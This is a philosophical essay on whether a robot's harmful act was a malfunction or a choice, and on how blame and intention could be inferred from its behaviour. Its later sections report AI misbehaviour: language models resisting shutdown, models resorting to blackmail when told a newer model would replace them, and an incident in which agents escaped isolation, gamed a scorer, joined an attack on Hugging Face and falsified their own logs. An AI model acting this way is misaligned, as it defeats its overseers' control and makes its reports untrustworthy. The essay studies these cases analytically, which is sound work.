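Suppose the care robot falsely tells an elderly resident that her daughter phoned. This is a mistake if the robot misread the call log, but it looks more like a lie if the log correctly showed no call and the robot had registered this. Telling which it was would require evidence of what the robot took to be true, and people disagree about whether machines believe anything. Augustine and Aquinas held that every lie is wrong, so a wish to comfort the resident would not make a lie permissible. Robinson would ask whether the falsehood prevented a greater harm, and Gardner would also ask whether the robot told it for that reason. Even if none of this can be established, the resident can still complain that a machine she relied on gave her false information.

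The vehicle swerves to avoid five people and kills a cyclist. For Scanlon, the verdict depends on whether saving the five justifies an exception to the rule against killing. For Robinson, it depends on whether the five were in danger and swerving was the lesser harm. A defender of double effect needs to know whether the cyclist's death was a means of saving the five, and the physical facts of the crash may provide good evidence. If the vehicle would have missed the five whether or not the cyclist was there, hitting him did nothing to save them. The reasons theory is the hardest to apply. A vehicle that swerved because a faulty sensor falsely detected a wall, and happened to save five people, is in Dadson's position. Its logs might show that it had also detected the five, but that would not establish that it swerved because of them.

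### What silence still blocks

Hu is therefore right about only some acts. A robot's silence can prevent a verdict when the alleged wrong includes a belief, a ground or an aim, as in lying, direct discrimination and attempts. It can also prevent one when facts existed that could have justified the act and the correct theory requires the robot to have acted on them. But if no such facts existed, even Gardner can find the act unjustified without knowing the robot's reason, since no motive would make up for the missing justification.

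If justification always requires acting for a good reason, a robot that has no reasons could never be justified, and every harm it did might look like a wrong. Gardner avoids this problem because he thinks that justification and excuse apply only to agents that can respond to reasons. A robot without that ability would be in the same position as Hu's tiger. Samuel Mason (2023), in *Morality and Blame*, reaches a similar conclusion by defining a wrong act as one that breaks standards the agent would be blameworthy for breaking if it had no excuse. On that definition, a machine that could never be blameworthy could never do wrong, however much evidence there was about the act. The verdicts in the table assume that moral or legal standards apply to the robot.

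A robot's inability to give its reasons makes it harder to blame the robot than to judge its act wrongful. The woman who refused resuscitation can know that the treatment was wrongful and still not know what attitude to take towards the robot. If it reasonably relied on a misfiled chart, Robinson and Gardner would both say it had at most an excuse, but an excuse is enough to make blame unfitting. If it acted out of respect for life, she might think it arrogant. If it was trying to improve the ward's figures, it used her. These differences concern what the robot was ultimately trying to achieve, which she cannot learn from the refusal form.

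## What separates a malfunction from a choice?

The woman whom the robot doctor resuscitated against her will does not know what attitude to take towards it. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson described two attitudes in his essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). We usually regard people as participants in relationships with us. We resent them if they treat us with contempt, feel grateful if they help us, and expect an answer if we complain. Strawson calls these responses reactive attitudes. But we can also take an objective attitude to someone and see them as a person to manage, treat, cure or avoid. We can fight or even negotiate with someone we see this way, he says, but we cannot quarrel or reason with them.

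Strawson also considers what makes people give up their resentment. If a man treads on your foot and says he didn't see it, his plea excuses what The Open University's course on the essay calls the action, but not the agent. You stop resenting what he did, but you still see him as someone you could resent. Other pleas excuse the agent, because he was temporarily not himself or because of who he is, as with a child or an addict. Similarly, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, we view an accident objectively but still treat the person who caused it as a participant, whereas with severe mental illness we may take the objective attitude to the person.

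A hospital that tells the woman "the robot malfunctioned" could be making either plea. It could mean the robot misread a form this time, which would excuse the action. Or it could mean the robot is only a machine and nothing it does can express disrespect, in which case she should never resent it.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances we take to explain and predict behaviour, which Stuart and Kneer (2021) illustrate with cars in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. We take the physical stance when we explain the engine by the chemistry of burning petrol. We take the design stance when we say that the car will speed up because the accelerator pedal lets more air into the engine. We take the intentional stance, which treats a thing as if it had beliefs and desires, when we say that a self-driving car is indicating because it "wants" to change lanes. The design stance works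 only while the car does what its designers intended. If it breaks down, a mechanic has to return to the physics.

Taking the intentional stance does not require taking Strawson's participant attitude. A chess player may predict her computer's next move by supposing that it wants to trap her queen, without resenting it when it does. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) counts the chess computer Deep Blue as an intentional system because attributing beliefs and desires to it explains and predicts what it does. He asks whether such "skeletal" beliefs and desires could amount to the guilty mind that criminal law requires, and answers "not quite". But he finds it hard to say what is missing as long as we think only about chess, because a chess computer has no opportunity to do anything culpable.

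The opposite extreme is a 1981 accident at a Kawasaki factory in Japan, where a malfunctioning robotic arm pushed a repairman against a machine and crushed him. Dennett kept a newspaper clipping headlined "Robot killed repairman", but he regards the death as an ordinary industrial accident. The repairman had not shut down the arm properly, and nobody needs to suppose that the arm wanted anything.

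### The crew's problem with HAL

HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is harder to classify. HAL runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter and reports that a unit controlling the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts David Bowman and Frank Poole test the unit and find nothing wrong. An identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL is mistaken, but HAL blames the discrepancy on human error.

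The two men have to decide whether HAL's report was an error or part of a plan. An error would make HAL a faulty machine, and they could discuss repairs in front of it. If the report was part of a plan, they should talk where HAL cannot hear them. They do talk privately, but they treat the matter as one of reliability. According to Northern Public Radio's *When Robots Attack, Who's Responsible?*, they decide that HAL has made serious errors and resolve to take control of the ship. HAL finds out and kills Poole and three other crew members. When Bowman asks to be let back in, HAL refuses, telling him that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise.

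This is a reason explanation, and it makes the killings look like a choice, but it does not show that the original fault report was one. HAL might have made an honest mistake about the antenna and begun planning only when it learned that the crew meant to disconnect it. In Arthur C. Clarke's novels, HAL instead breaks down because it was built to report information accurately but has orders to conceal the mission's purpose from the crew. On that account, someone might make both of Strawson's pleas for HAL, saying that the orders put it in an impossible position and that the conflict drove it mad.

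### How people get from a harm to blame

Strawson and Dennett describe attitudes that people can take, but not how people get from a harmful event to blaming somebody for it. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, suggest that they work through a sequence of questions, which the three psychologists call the Path Model of Blame. For the death of John, the patient whom the robot doctor did not resuscitate, the questions would be:

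1. Did something happen that violates a norm? John wanted treatment and died without it.
2. Did an agent cause it? Perhaps the robot did, or perhaps a nurse had switched it off.
3. Did the agent do it intentionally?
4. If it was intentional, what were the agent's reasons? Blame is minimal if they justify the act and maximal if they don't.
5. If it was unintentional, should the agent have prevented it, and could it have done so?

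The answer to the third question determines which of the last two comes next, so nobody answers both about the same act. Malle and colleagues tested this order in their own laboratory by telling participants about a bad event and letting them ask for more information. Participants who knew only that something bad had happened mostly asked what caused it. Those who knew that an agent had caused it mostly asked whether the agent meant to, and those who knew it was intentional mostly asked why. In another version, participants accepted or refused particular pieces of information, and the same pattern appeared even with only two seconds to respond.

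Another experiment tested how people revise their judgment when they learn that an act they took for an accident was intentional. Most participants who read that "Eric broke Monica's arm" assumed it was an accident. They took longer to revise their judgment after learning Eric's reason for breaking it, which implied that he meant to, than after learning whether he could have prevented it. People judging a learned system could have to make this kind of revision several times if investigators first report a sensor failure and then find that the sensor was working.

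The Path Model also explains why people might call a robot's act wrong before they are ready to blame the robot. Malle and colleagues argue that blame requires a warrant, meaning that people who blame someone must be able to give grounds for it. Those grounds concern the agent, including what she knew, what she was trying to do and whether she could have prevented the harm. By contrast, it is acceptable to say that an act is just wrong without being able to explain why. People who call an act wrong often assert only that it broke a norm.

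Some evidence suggests that people separate the two judgments this way. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, participants in the United States, Japan and Germany judged an action by either a human or a robot pilot. They rated it about equally wrong in both cases, but held the robot considerably less responsible, especially in Germany. The robot's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale.

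An agent's state of mind can still matter to wrongness, even though calling an act wrong does not require warrant. Malle and colleagues discuss a model by the psychologist Fiery Cushman in which judgments of wrongness depend mainly on what the agent believed and wanted. They also say that research had not yet established whether people consider a justified act, such as killing in self-defence, wrong. So a family that knows nothing about why a robot acted can call its act wrong without breaking any social rule, but they might judge it differently if they knew more.

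### Where the missing reason stops the process

When a robot gives no reasons, the first difficulty is judging whether it acted intentionally. According to the model, people judge an act intentional if the agent had a relevant desire, belief and intention, the skill to do it, and awareness of doing it. They can often tell at a glance. Someone who sees a teenager bump into a passer-by, hold a wallet for a moment and run off doesn't have to ask whether it was deliberate. But people have no familiar script for a robot that stands beside a dying man and does nothing, so they cannot tell whether to treat its inaction as intentional.

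Suppose the hospital establishes that the robot decided to let John die and did not malfunction. The family still cannot say how much blame the robot deserves. It might deserve very little if it acted out of mercy and a great deal if it acted to save money, and the family cannot tell which without knowing its reason. Averaging the two would be meaningless, because the result would correspond to a reason that the robot may not have had.

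If the death was unintentional, the family can determine much more without knowing the robot's motive. The robot's job obliged it to respond when John collapsed. Whether it could have responded depends on its sensors, its training and what it had detected, all of which engineers can investigate. The same questions apply to people. Malle and colleagues mention that when a dog bites a child in a park, onlookers look for an owner who should have prevented it. The robot doctor's manufacturers and hospital are in a similar position to that owner.

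Both branches assume that the robot can be a target of blame. In the Path Model, an agent can be one only if it can understand and remember norms and adjust its behaviour to them. A robot that could not do this would be like Hu's tiger, and the family would leave the path at the second question, however clear the robot's reasons were.

Even intention is less clear than the model implies. If the robot read another patient's chart and believed that John had refused resuscitation, it withheld treatment intentionally but defied his wishes unintentionally. These are two descriptions of the same act, so whether it was intentional depends on which one the family have in mind. Asking whether the robot malfunctioned or made a choice would not help them, because its parts may all have worked and it never chose to defy John.

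### Five explanations of one false report

Several quite different things could have produced HAL's false report about the antenna. Departing from the film where necessary, suppose that one of these explanations is true:

- **Component fault.** A damaged circuit generates the warning regardless of what the antenna is doing.
- **False belief about the situation.** Interference makes the antenna's readings look exactly like those of a failing unit, so HAL concludes that it is failing.
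- **Misunderstood instruction.** The designers told HAL to report any unit that could fail during the mission. They meant any unit that was likely to fail, but HAL took them literally.
- **Wrong objective, competently pursued.** During training, engineers rewarded HAL for finding faults, and it learned to produce fault reports whether or not there were faults.
- **Contestable weighing of reasons.** HAL thinks that messages from Earth may lead the crew to abandon the mission. It invents a fault to interrupt them, because it takes the mission to matter more than being honest with the crew.

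Bowman and Poole might call a faulty circuit, a badly worded instruction or a wrong objective an error, and call it a plan if HAL had weighed the mission against honesty. But a repair that works for one error may be useless for another, as replacing a circuit would not fix a badly worded instruction. A wrong objective fits neither label well, since HAL would be reporting faults on purpose without plotting against the crew. Arguing with HAL about whether it was right would make little sense unless it had weighed the mission against honesty.

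The explanations of John's death divide in the same way. The dead sensor is a component fault, and the misread chart produced a false belief. Mercy and the wish to save three other patients involve weighing one consideration against another. The robot that saved money is harder to classify. It might have learned the wrong objective, misunderstood an instruction to avoid waste, or correctly followed the hospital's instructions. In the last case, the family's complaint is against the hospital's managers.

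The table gives one piece of evidence that would help to separate each pair of explanations.

| Pair | Evidence that would separate them |
|---|---|
| Component fault or false belief | Give the same data to an undamaged copy. If it makes the same mistake, a damaged component is not the explanation. |
| Component fault or misunderstood instruction | Reword the instruction. This should clear up a misunderstanding but will not mend a component. |
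| Component fault or wrong objective | Block the robot's usual method. A robot pursuing an objective may find another, but a broken part will not. |
| Component fault or contestable weighing | Change how much is at stake. A weighing should respond to the change, but a fault usually will not. |
| False belief or misunderstood instruction | Correct the facts and the instruction separately, and see which correction changes the behaviour. |
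| False belief or wrong objective | Correct the facts. A robot with the wrong objective will carry on if the behaviour still serves it. |
| False belief or contestable weighing | Compare what the robot registered with what was true. If it had the facts right, only its weighing is open to dispute. |
| Misunderstood instruction or wrong objective | Clarify the instruction. A robot with the wrong objective may carry on, or comply only while someone is watching. |
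| Misunderstood instruction or contestable weighing | Ask the person who gave the instruction whether it settled the matter or left it to the robot's judgment. |
| Wrong objective or contestable weighing | Increase the consideration that the robot seems to neglect. If no amount changes its decision, its objective may leave that consideration out. |

HAL's crew had a version of the first test, because the computer on Earth contradicted HAL's report. If both computers had the same data, misleading readings alone would not explain the mistake. But the crew could not tell from the disagreement whether HAL had a damaged circuit or a secret plan.

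The last pair, a wrong objective and a bad weighing, is the hardest to separate, and there may be no sharp boundary between them. A robot that gives a patient's wishes almost no weight will behave very much like one that gives them none. A refusal to trade one consideration against another does not always indicate a defect, either. A doctor who thinks she must never kill a patient for his organs will not change her mind when the number of recipients rises from three to thirty. On the view associated with McDowell, some moral reasons silence others, and a good doctor would refuse in just this way. An observer therefore needs some moral view of her own to tell a principled refusal from a defect.

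The explanations can also combine. A robot might have a false belief because of a damaged sensor, or misunderstand an instruction because it has learned the wrong objective. Investigators who find a broken part may not have found the whole explanation.

### Is a learned wrong objective a defect?

Suppose a developer wants a robot to keep a hospital ward safe and rewards it during training when few alarms sound. The robot learns to switch alarms off. When staff move the alarms to another corridor, it goes there and switches them off too. A patient then dies because her alarm was switched off.

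There is a good case that nothing malfunctioned. The robot's sensors, motors and processors all worked, and its training found behaviour that scored well. The robot also pursued its objective skilfully, and we can predict its behaviour much better by treating it as having goals (the intentional stance) than by listing its components. For example, someone who assumes that it wants the alarms off will correctly predict that it will follow them down the corridor.

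But the developer did not mean the robot to have this objective. If the objective counts as part of the system, that part does not work as its makers intended, and the death resulted from a malfunction. Product liability law distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A car with one badly fitted brake has a manufacturing defect, but if every car of that model has brakes that are too weak, the design is defective even though the factory followed it perfectly. The ward robot is more like the second car, since every copy with the same training would have the same objective.

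We can call the robot's objective a defect and still call its switching off a particular alarm a choice, at least in the limited sense that the robot selected this as a means to an end. Both descriptions can be true because the first compares the robot with what its makers wanted, and the second explains its act by what it was pursuing. Similarly, a man whose parents taught him to be callous still chooses his cruel acts, although Strawson counts unfortunate formative circumstances among the things that may lead us to take the objective attitude. But the man's callousness is not a defect in the same sense, because nobody built him to a specification.

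Even if a robot made a choice, it may not be to blame for it. A robot that aims to keep alarms silent may not know that patients depend on them. In that case, calling its behavior a choice helps us predict what it will do but doesn't justify blaming it.

Each description also has practical consequences. Calling the objective a defect directs attention to the developer and to other copies of the robot. Calling the act a choice warns the staff that the robot, unlike a broken circuit, may resist a simple repair or find a way around it, as HAL did when it killed people to avoid being disconnected.

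### What people assume about a robot's mind

Most people who judge a robot will not have this kind of evidence. Malle and colleagues suggest that people often rely on "preset" answers, such as the assumption that a rival always means harm. If people also have preset answers about robots, they may blame a robot even when it gives no reason.

Much of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read a short story and answer questions about it. Stuart and Kneer recruited Americans online and analysed the answers of 513 of them. In their story, Jarvis manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser to increase the yield, although it pollutes the groundwater. The story had twelve versions, which varied whether Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that "can make its own decisions", whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether heavy rain diluted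 the fertiliser or a dry season left many people seriously ill. Each participant read one version and answered on scales from 1 to 7.

Participants judged the act about equally wrong whether a human, a company or a robot had done it. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution strongly affected how wrong they judged the act and how much they blamed Jarvis. They attributed similar knowledge to all three, and similarly little desire to pollute the water. Stuart and Kneer also let them say that Jarvis merely "had information" about the pollution, or "knew" in quotation marks. Participants did not favour these more cautious descriptions for the robot, which the researchers take as evidence that people really attribute knowledge to robots.

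That conclusion seems too strong. Half the participants were told outright that Jarvis knew, so agreeing with this afterwards may show only that they had read the story carefully. Participants also rated each description separately and could agree with all of them, so someone who agreed that a robot "had information" and also that it "knew" may not have thought about the difference. Nobody had to guess why Jarvis used the fertiliser, because the story said that it was to increase the yield.

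The results for blame were less uniform. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the human or the company. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that real harm makes people look for a human who can take responsibility. The drop in blame for the robot needs replication, because it was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't.

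Stuart and Kneer also describe a study by van der Woerdt and Haselager that more closely addresses the difference between a malfunction and a choice. People blamed a robot more, and attributed more agency to it, when it seemed to have failed from lack of effort rather than lack of ability. A robot's movements may therefore affect whether people think it acted intentionally, even if nothing in its workings corresponds to effort.

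The wording of a vignette can also affect how people judge a robot's actions. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) describes seven experiments that compared good and bad consequences of actions by robots and humans. When the vignettes used language that refers to mental states, participants held the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but they did not rate its bad actions as more intentional. They rated humans higher on both responsibility and intentionality when the consequences were bad.

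The researchers then removed the mentalistic descriptions and clarified the question about moral responsibility. The pattern reversed, and participants rated actions with good consequences as more intentional than actions with bad ones, for both robots and humans. The researchers suggest that people default to charitable explanations when a story does not mention a culpable state of mind. They made both changes together, so the effect of each is hard to separate, although clarifying the responsibility question seems less likely to have changed answers about intention. If the researchers are right, a hospital's choice between writing "the robot decided not to treat him" and "the robot did not treat him" could affect whether readers see a wrong or an accident.

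### Suspicion of generous robots

People sometimes suspect bad motives when they have to guess at a reason. *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) examines "phantom costs", the hidden motives and risks that people imagine behind offers that seem too generous. It analyses responses from 664 Americans who imagined looking for a parking space in an unfamiliar area. A human or one of five robots pointed out a free space and, in half the versions, also offered $10 to anyone who parked there, without saying why.

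When a robot offered only a parking space, participants tended to give mechanistic explanations, such as its programming or its job. When it added $10, they gave more explanations that referred to what it wanted, believed or intended. Dennett's design stance suggests that people might instead put the money down to a fault. Lebrun and colleagues give the example of a vending machine that hands out too many snacks, which its users would probably think was broken. With the $10, participants' suspicion of hidden motives and risks rose from about 3.1 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale, averaged over all six agents, and this suspicion made them less likely to park there.

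The researchers expected participants to be more suspicious of more human-like agents. Participants were more suspicious of the human and a very lifelike android than of the other four robots, among which suspicion did not differ reliably. But participants who rated an agent as more human-like overall were less suspicious of it, perhaps because the rating included qualities such as friendliness and trustworthiness. Some participants also thought a person was controlling the robot remotely, and the more suspicious they were of the robot, the more they suspected that person.

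This is consistent with the finding about charitable explanations because the situations differ. The parking offer was itself strange, and participants had to decide whether to risk accepting it. People may be charitable about an unexplained accident that happened to someone else but suspicious of an unexplained offer made to them. John's family are personally affected, which makes suspicion more likely. But nobody in the parking experiment had been harmed, so the experiment can only suggest how the family would react.

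Two other studies give reasons to distrust these guesses. According to *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, people attribute a robot's behaviour to its disposition more strongly and more confidently than they do a human's. They may therefore infer that a robot had a bad objective when it only had a misleading chart. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* reports that emotional information about a robot can make it seem more intentional, and warns that people could wrongly hold it morally responsible as a result. A news story that begins with a grieving family might make the robot seem more intentional even if it contains no evidence about why the robot acted.

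Giving a reason does not always remove suspicion, since people may not believe it. *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) reports a separate experiment, with responses from 292 Americans who imagined a human or a small humanoid robot offering them a cookie, with or without $2 for eating it. The agent always explained that it had some cookies left over from having food with friends. Participants found this much less plausible from the robot, rating it 2.75 out of 7, compared with 5.45 for the human. The less plausible they found the explanation, the more bad intentions they attributed to the agent and the less they trusted it.

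The experiment does not establish that implausible explanations cause suspicion. It measured plausibility but did not vary it, and participants rated the agent's intentions before they rated its explanation. People who already distrusted the robot may have been less willing to believe what it said. Because every agent gave an explanation, we also cannot tell from the results whether the robot would have seemed more or less suspicious if it had said nothing.

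## Can the reasons be found without asking the machine?

The participants in these experiments had to guess at a robot's motives from a short story. The engineers who built the robot doctor could instead test it with a simulated patient just like John, change one fact about the case, and see whether it still let the patient die.

### Taking a reason away

People often test each other's motives this way. If a man says he visits his rich aunt out of affection, but stops when she gives her money away, his relatives will conclude that he was after the money. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define intention formally along these lines. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer its act to the alternative had that outcome been guaranteed either way.

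The definition uses a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations describing what affects what. An agent that is unsure which model is right gives each one a probability. It also gives every complete way things could turn out a utility, a number for how much it values that result. Suppose the agent does *a* when it could have done *b*. EU(*a*) is the expected utility of *a*. EU(*b*, O fixed) is the expected utility of doing *b* while a set of outcomes, O, turns out exactly as it would have under *a*. The agent intended to affect everything in O if two conditions hold:

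1. EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, O fixed), so that *b* is at least as good once O is settled.
2. No smaller set of outcomes within O meets condition 1.

The second condition keeps out by-products that happen to accompany the outcome the agent wanted.

For the robot doctor, suppose that relieving John's pain is worth +4, saving the three other patients is worth +30, overriding John's wishes is worth −10, and the tiny chance of an extra week is worth 0. These numbers are only illustrative.

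| What is guaranteed anyway | Withhold | Resuscitate | Lead for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Organs for the three patients | 24 | 30 | −6 |
| Relief of John's pain | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| Both | 24 | 34 | −10 |

If another hospital supplies the organs, resuscitating John no longer means losing three lives, and it becomes the robot's better choice. If a drug will relieve his pain anyway, the robot still lets him die. The organs were therefore its operative reason. Guaranteeing both outcomes also changes the decision, but guaranteeing the organs alone is enough, so condition 2 excludes the pair. The robot did not intend to override John's wishes either, because a guarantee that somebody would override them anyway would only have made resuscitation less attractive.

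Few human doctors could give John's family such a precise answer, but it omits that the robot also valued relieving his pain. Pain relief does not count as intended under the test because it carried too little weight to change the decision. If overriding John's wishes had counted for −32, withholding would have led by only 2 points, and guaranteeing pain relief would have reversed the decision. Pain relief would then count as intended, although the robot valued it the same as before.

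The result can also depend on which alternatives we compare the choice with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a philanthropist, Daniel, who pays for five schools and four clinics. He could have chosen two schools and five clinics, or done nothing. He values each school and each clinic equally, and running either programme has a small cost. If we compare his choice with both alternatives, he intended only the schools, because he would have switched to the other programme if five schools were guaranteed anyway. If we compare it only with doing nothing, he intended both. They think the second answer is right and let the investigator choose the comparison. That is sensible for Daniel, but in a dispute about a death, the hospital and the family might choose different comparisons.

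Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately from intention. An agent is more blameworthy for an outcome the more its act raised the probability of that outcome compared with an alternative, and less blameworthy if the alternative was burdensome. Resuscitation would have given John a 0.1% chance of surviving the week, so the robot's blameworthiness for his death that week is at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether its aim was to obtain the organs or to save money. Its blameworthiness for overriding his wishes, which might be closer to his family's complaint, could be as high as 1.

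### Watching what the machine does instead

A learned system usually has no list of values where an engineer could look up the +30. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, therefore add a version of the test that needs only behaviour. Under this version, a system intended an outcome if it acts differently when that outcome is guaranteed. As in the original definition, the investigator should look for the smallest set of guaranteed outcomes that produces a change.

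They apply it to a program that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When other researchers then put the coin in front of the character, the program ignored it and kept running to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough to explain why the program ran right. A second program, trained with coins in various places, stopped heading for the end once it had the coin. Both programs would look the same to someone who watched them only on the original levels.

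Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, it told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it gave advice about the aspirin instead. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

The new definition also corrects a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. For example, a video app might earn a reward whenever its user keeps watching, and the user might sometimes fall asleep with it running. The app cannot make him fall asleep. Yet if it earns the highest reward when he does, then under the older definition it intends him to "watch" only when he is asleep. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only if, in the agent's own model of the world, its decision caused that outcome.

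They prove that the behavioural test gives the same results as a test based on the agent's beliefs and values under two assumptions. The agent must choose the best policy in every altered situation, and it must change its policy only when it strictly gains by doing so. They think GPT-4 comes close enough for the test to be useful, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet these assumptions. The test is also very permissive. It implies that a thermostat "intends" to warm the room, because the thermostat would switch the heating off if the sun guaranteed a warm room. Someone who thinks that acting for a reason requires seeing something good in the act will want more evidence.

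One example from Ward and colleagues shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. They offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have registered what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence changed something besides the outcome it was meant to guarantee.

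The same could happen with the robot doctor. An engineer who adds "organs available from another donor" to John's file guarantees the organs but also puts the word "organs" next to a dying man's name. If the robot then resuscitates him, it may have lost its reason to let him die, or the word may have triggered a caution it learned in training. She could check by adding a note that mentions organs without guaranteeing any.

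### Did the models resist shutdown to survive?

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models were warned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some interfered with the shutdown and kept solving problems. This could have been self-preservation, or an attempt to finish the task that the shutdown would interrupt.

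In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers tried to separate the two explanations using Gemini 2.5 Pro. They built a similar test and varied the instructions, running each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately, so even looking around first counted as a failure.

| Situation | Runs in which the model complied |
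|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Request to shut down only after the task is finished | 100% |

The last row is close to the test that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe. Once the maths was finished, resisting shutdown could no longer help with it, and the model stopped resisting. If staying on had been a goal in itself, the model should still have resisted. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three situations, with 500 runs of each.

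The rows about clearer instructions are weaker evidence about survival, because an instruction can change behaviour without removing the desire behind it. An office worker who stops taking biscuits after a notice goes up may still want them. The researchers accept that a mild preference for staying switched on could remain, and that their instructions might fail in a slightly different test.

The researchers also read the reasoning that Gemini wrote before it acted. When the model had been told to allow shutdown but did not comply, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real puzzle. Without the instruction, it wrote this in 33% of the non-compliant runs. One researcher compared the model's position to an escape room. If a voice announced that taking the key would end the game early,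 most players would assume that getting around this was the puzzle. Such written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision, but here it fits what happened when the researchers changed the instructions.

Palisade's follow-up work suggests that misunderstanding may not fully explain the models' resistance. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer instructions reduced resistance in OpenAI's models but often did not end it. One version told the model that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own test and confirmed that it worked less well than Google DeepMind's wording. One possible reason is that Google DeepMind had also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, after noticing that the model sometimes did nothing because it thought this was how to accept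 a shutdown. That misunderstanding could explain some failures under Google DeepMind's strict standard, but Palisade counted only successful sabotage, not inaction.

Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports over 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. If unclear priorities were the whole problem, putting the instruction in the system prompt should, if anything, have made the models more likely to obey it. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance.

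The two groups disagree less about motive than this suggests. Palisade's paper also describes the models as subverting the shutdown in order to complete a task. The groups still disagree about how to describe that behavior. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that is fetching coffee and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it has done so. On their definition, the robot intends to stay on, but only as a means of getting the coffee. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post similarly argued that models would resist shutdown to achieve almost any goal, and that this had always been the danger. Another participant replied that a goal someone can override with an instruction is much less worrying than one the model keeps from task to task.

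The evidence therefore suggests that the models in this test acted to finish their task rather than to survive, but it doesn't extend to every test. Another commenter pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which most models resorted to blackmail when told that a newer model would replace them, even though they had no explicit goal. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up.

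### Records made at the time

All these tests need a copy of the system and an accurate description of the situation it faced. In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", like the flight recorder in an aircraft. It would continuously store the robot's sensor data and the relevant parts of its internal state.

In John's case, such a recorder could quickly rule out some explanations by showing that the sensor was dead or that the robot had opened another patient's chart. It would be less useful for deciding whether the reason was mercy or organs if the robot had registered both the pain and the waiting list. But it could preserve the exact inputs, the software version and any random numbers the robot used. Engineers would need these to recreate the same decision, rather than a similar one, and then remove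 one consideration at a time.

Investigators recently had to infer motives from records on a much larger scale. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. It had meant to isolate about 1,200 of them from each other, but they began communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the board.

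METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers to the tasks. The agents discussed this aim openly in their reasoning. Their situation was also something like an accidental guarantee test, because they had already worked out how to produce the correct answers and could have stopped there if answers were all they wanted. Many were confident that nobody could solve their tasks in the intended way. They carried on because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but it would have accepted the ones they had.

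METR's explanation of why so many agents joined is less secure. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack, over 90% took part. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks, but thought it would be useful to the group and were inclined to help their "peers". Some had risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. But agents on the board also gave each other assignments, and one researcher told METR that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that joined might have been helping its peers, following what it took to be an instruction, or both. At least one agent refused, so the situation alone did not determine what an agent would do. In its reasoning, quoted in the LessWrong copy of the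 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, that agent called another agent's activity malicious.

A rerun might have told these explanations apart. METR could have told new copies of the agents how the scorer really worked, or removed the assignments from the board, and checked whether they still joined. But about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the attack, and METR could not query it.

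Some agents had also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. METR found only small, obvious experiments of this kind but could not rule out subtler ones. Nobody could read so much material in six days, so METR gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had powered the other 5% or so of the agents. Its summaries often adopted the agent's point of view, and METR warns that they may be too charitable. This matters more for motive than for the sequence of events, because a sympathetic reader can easily describe obedience as altruism.

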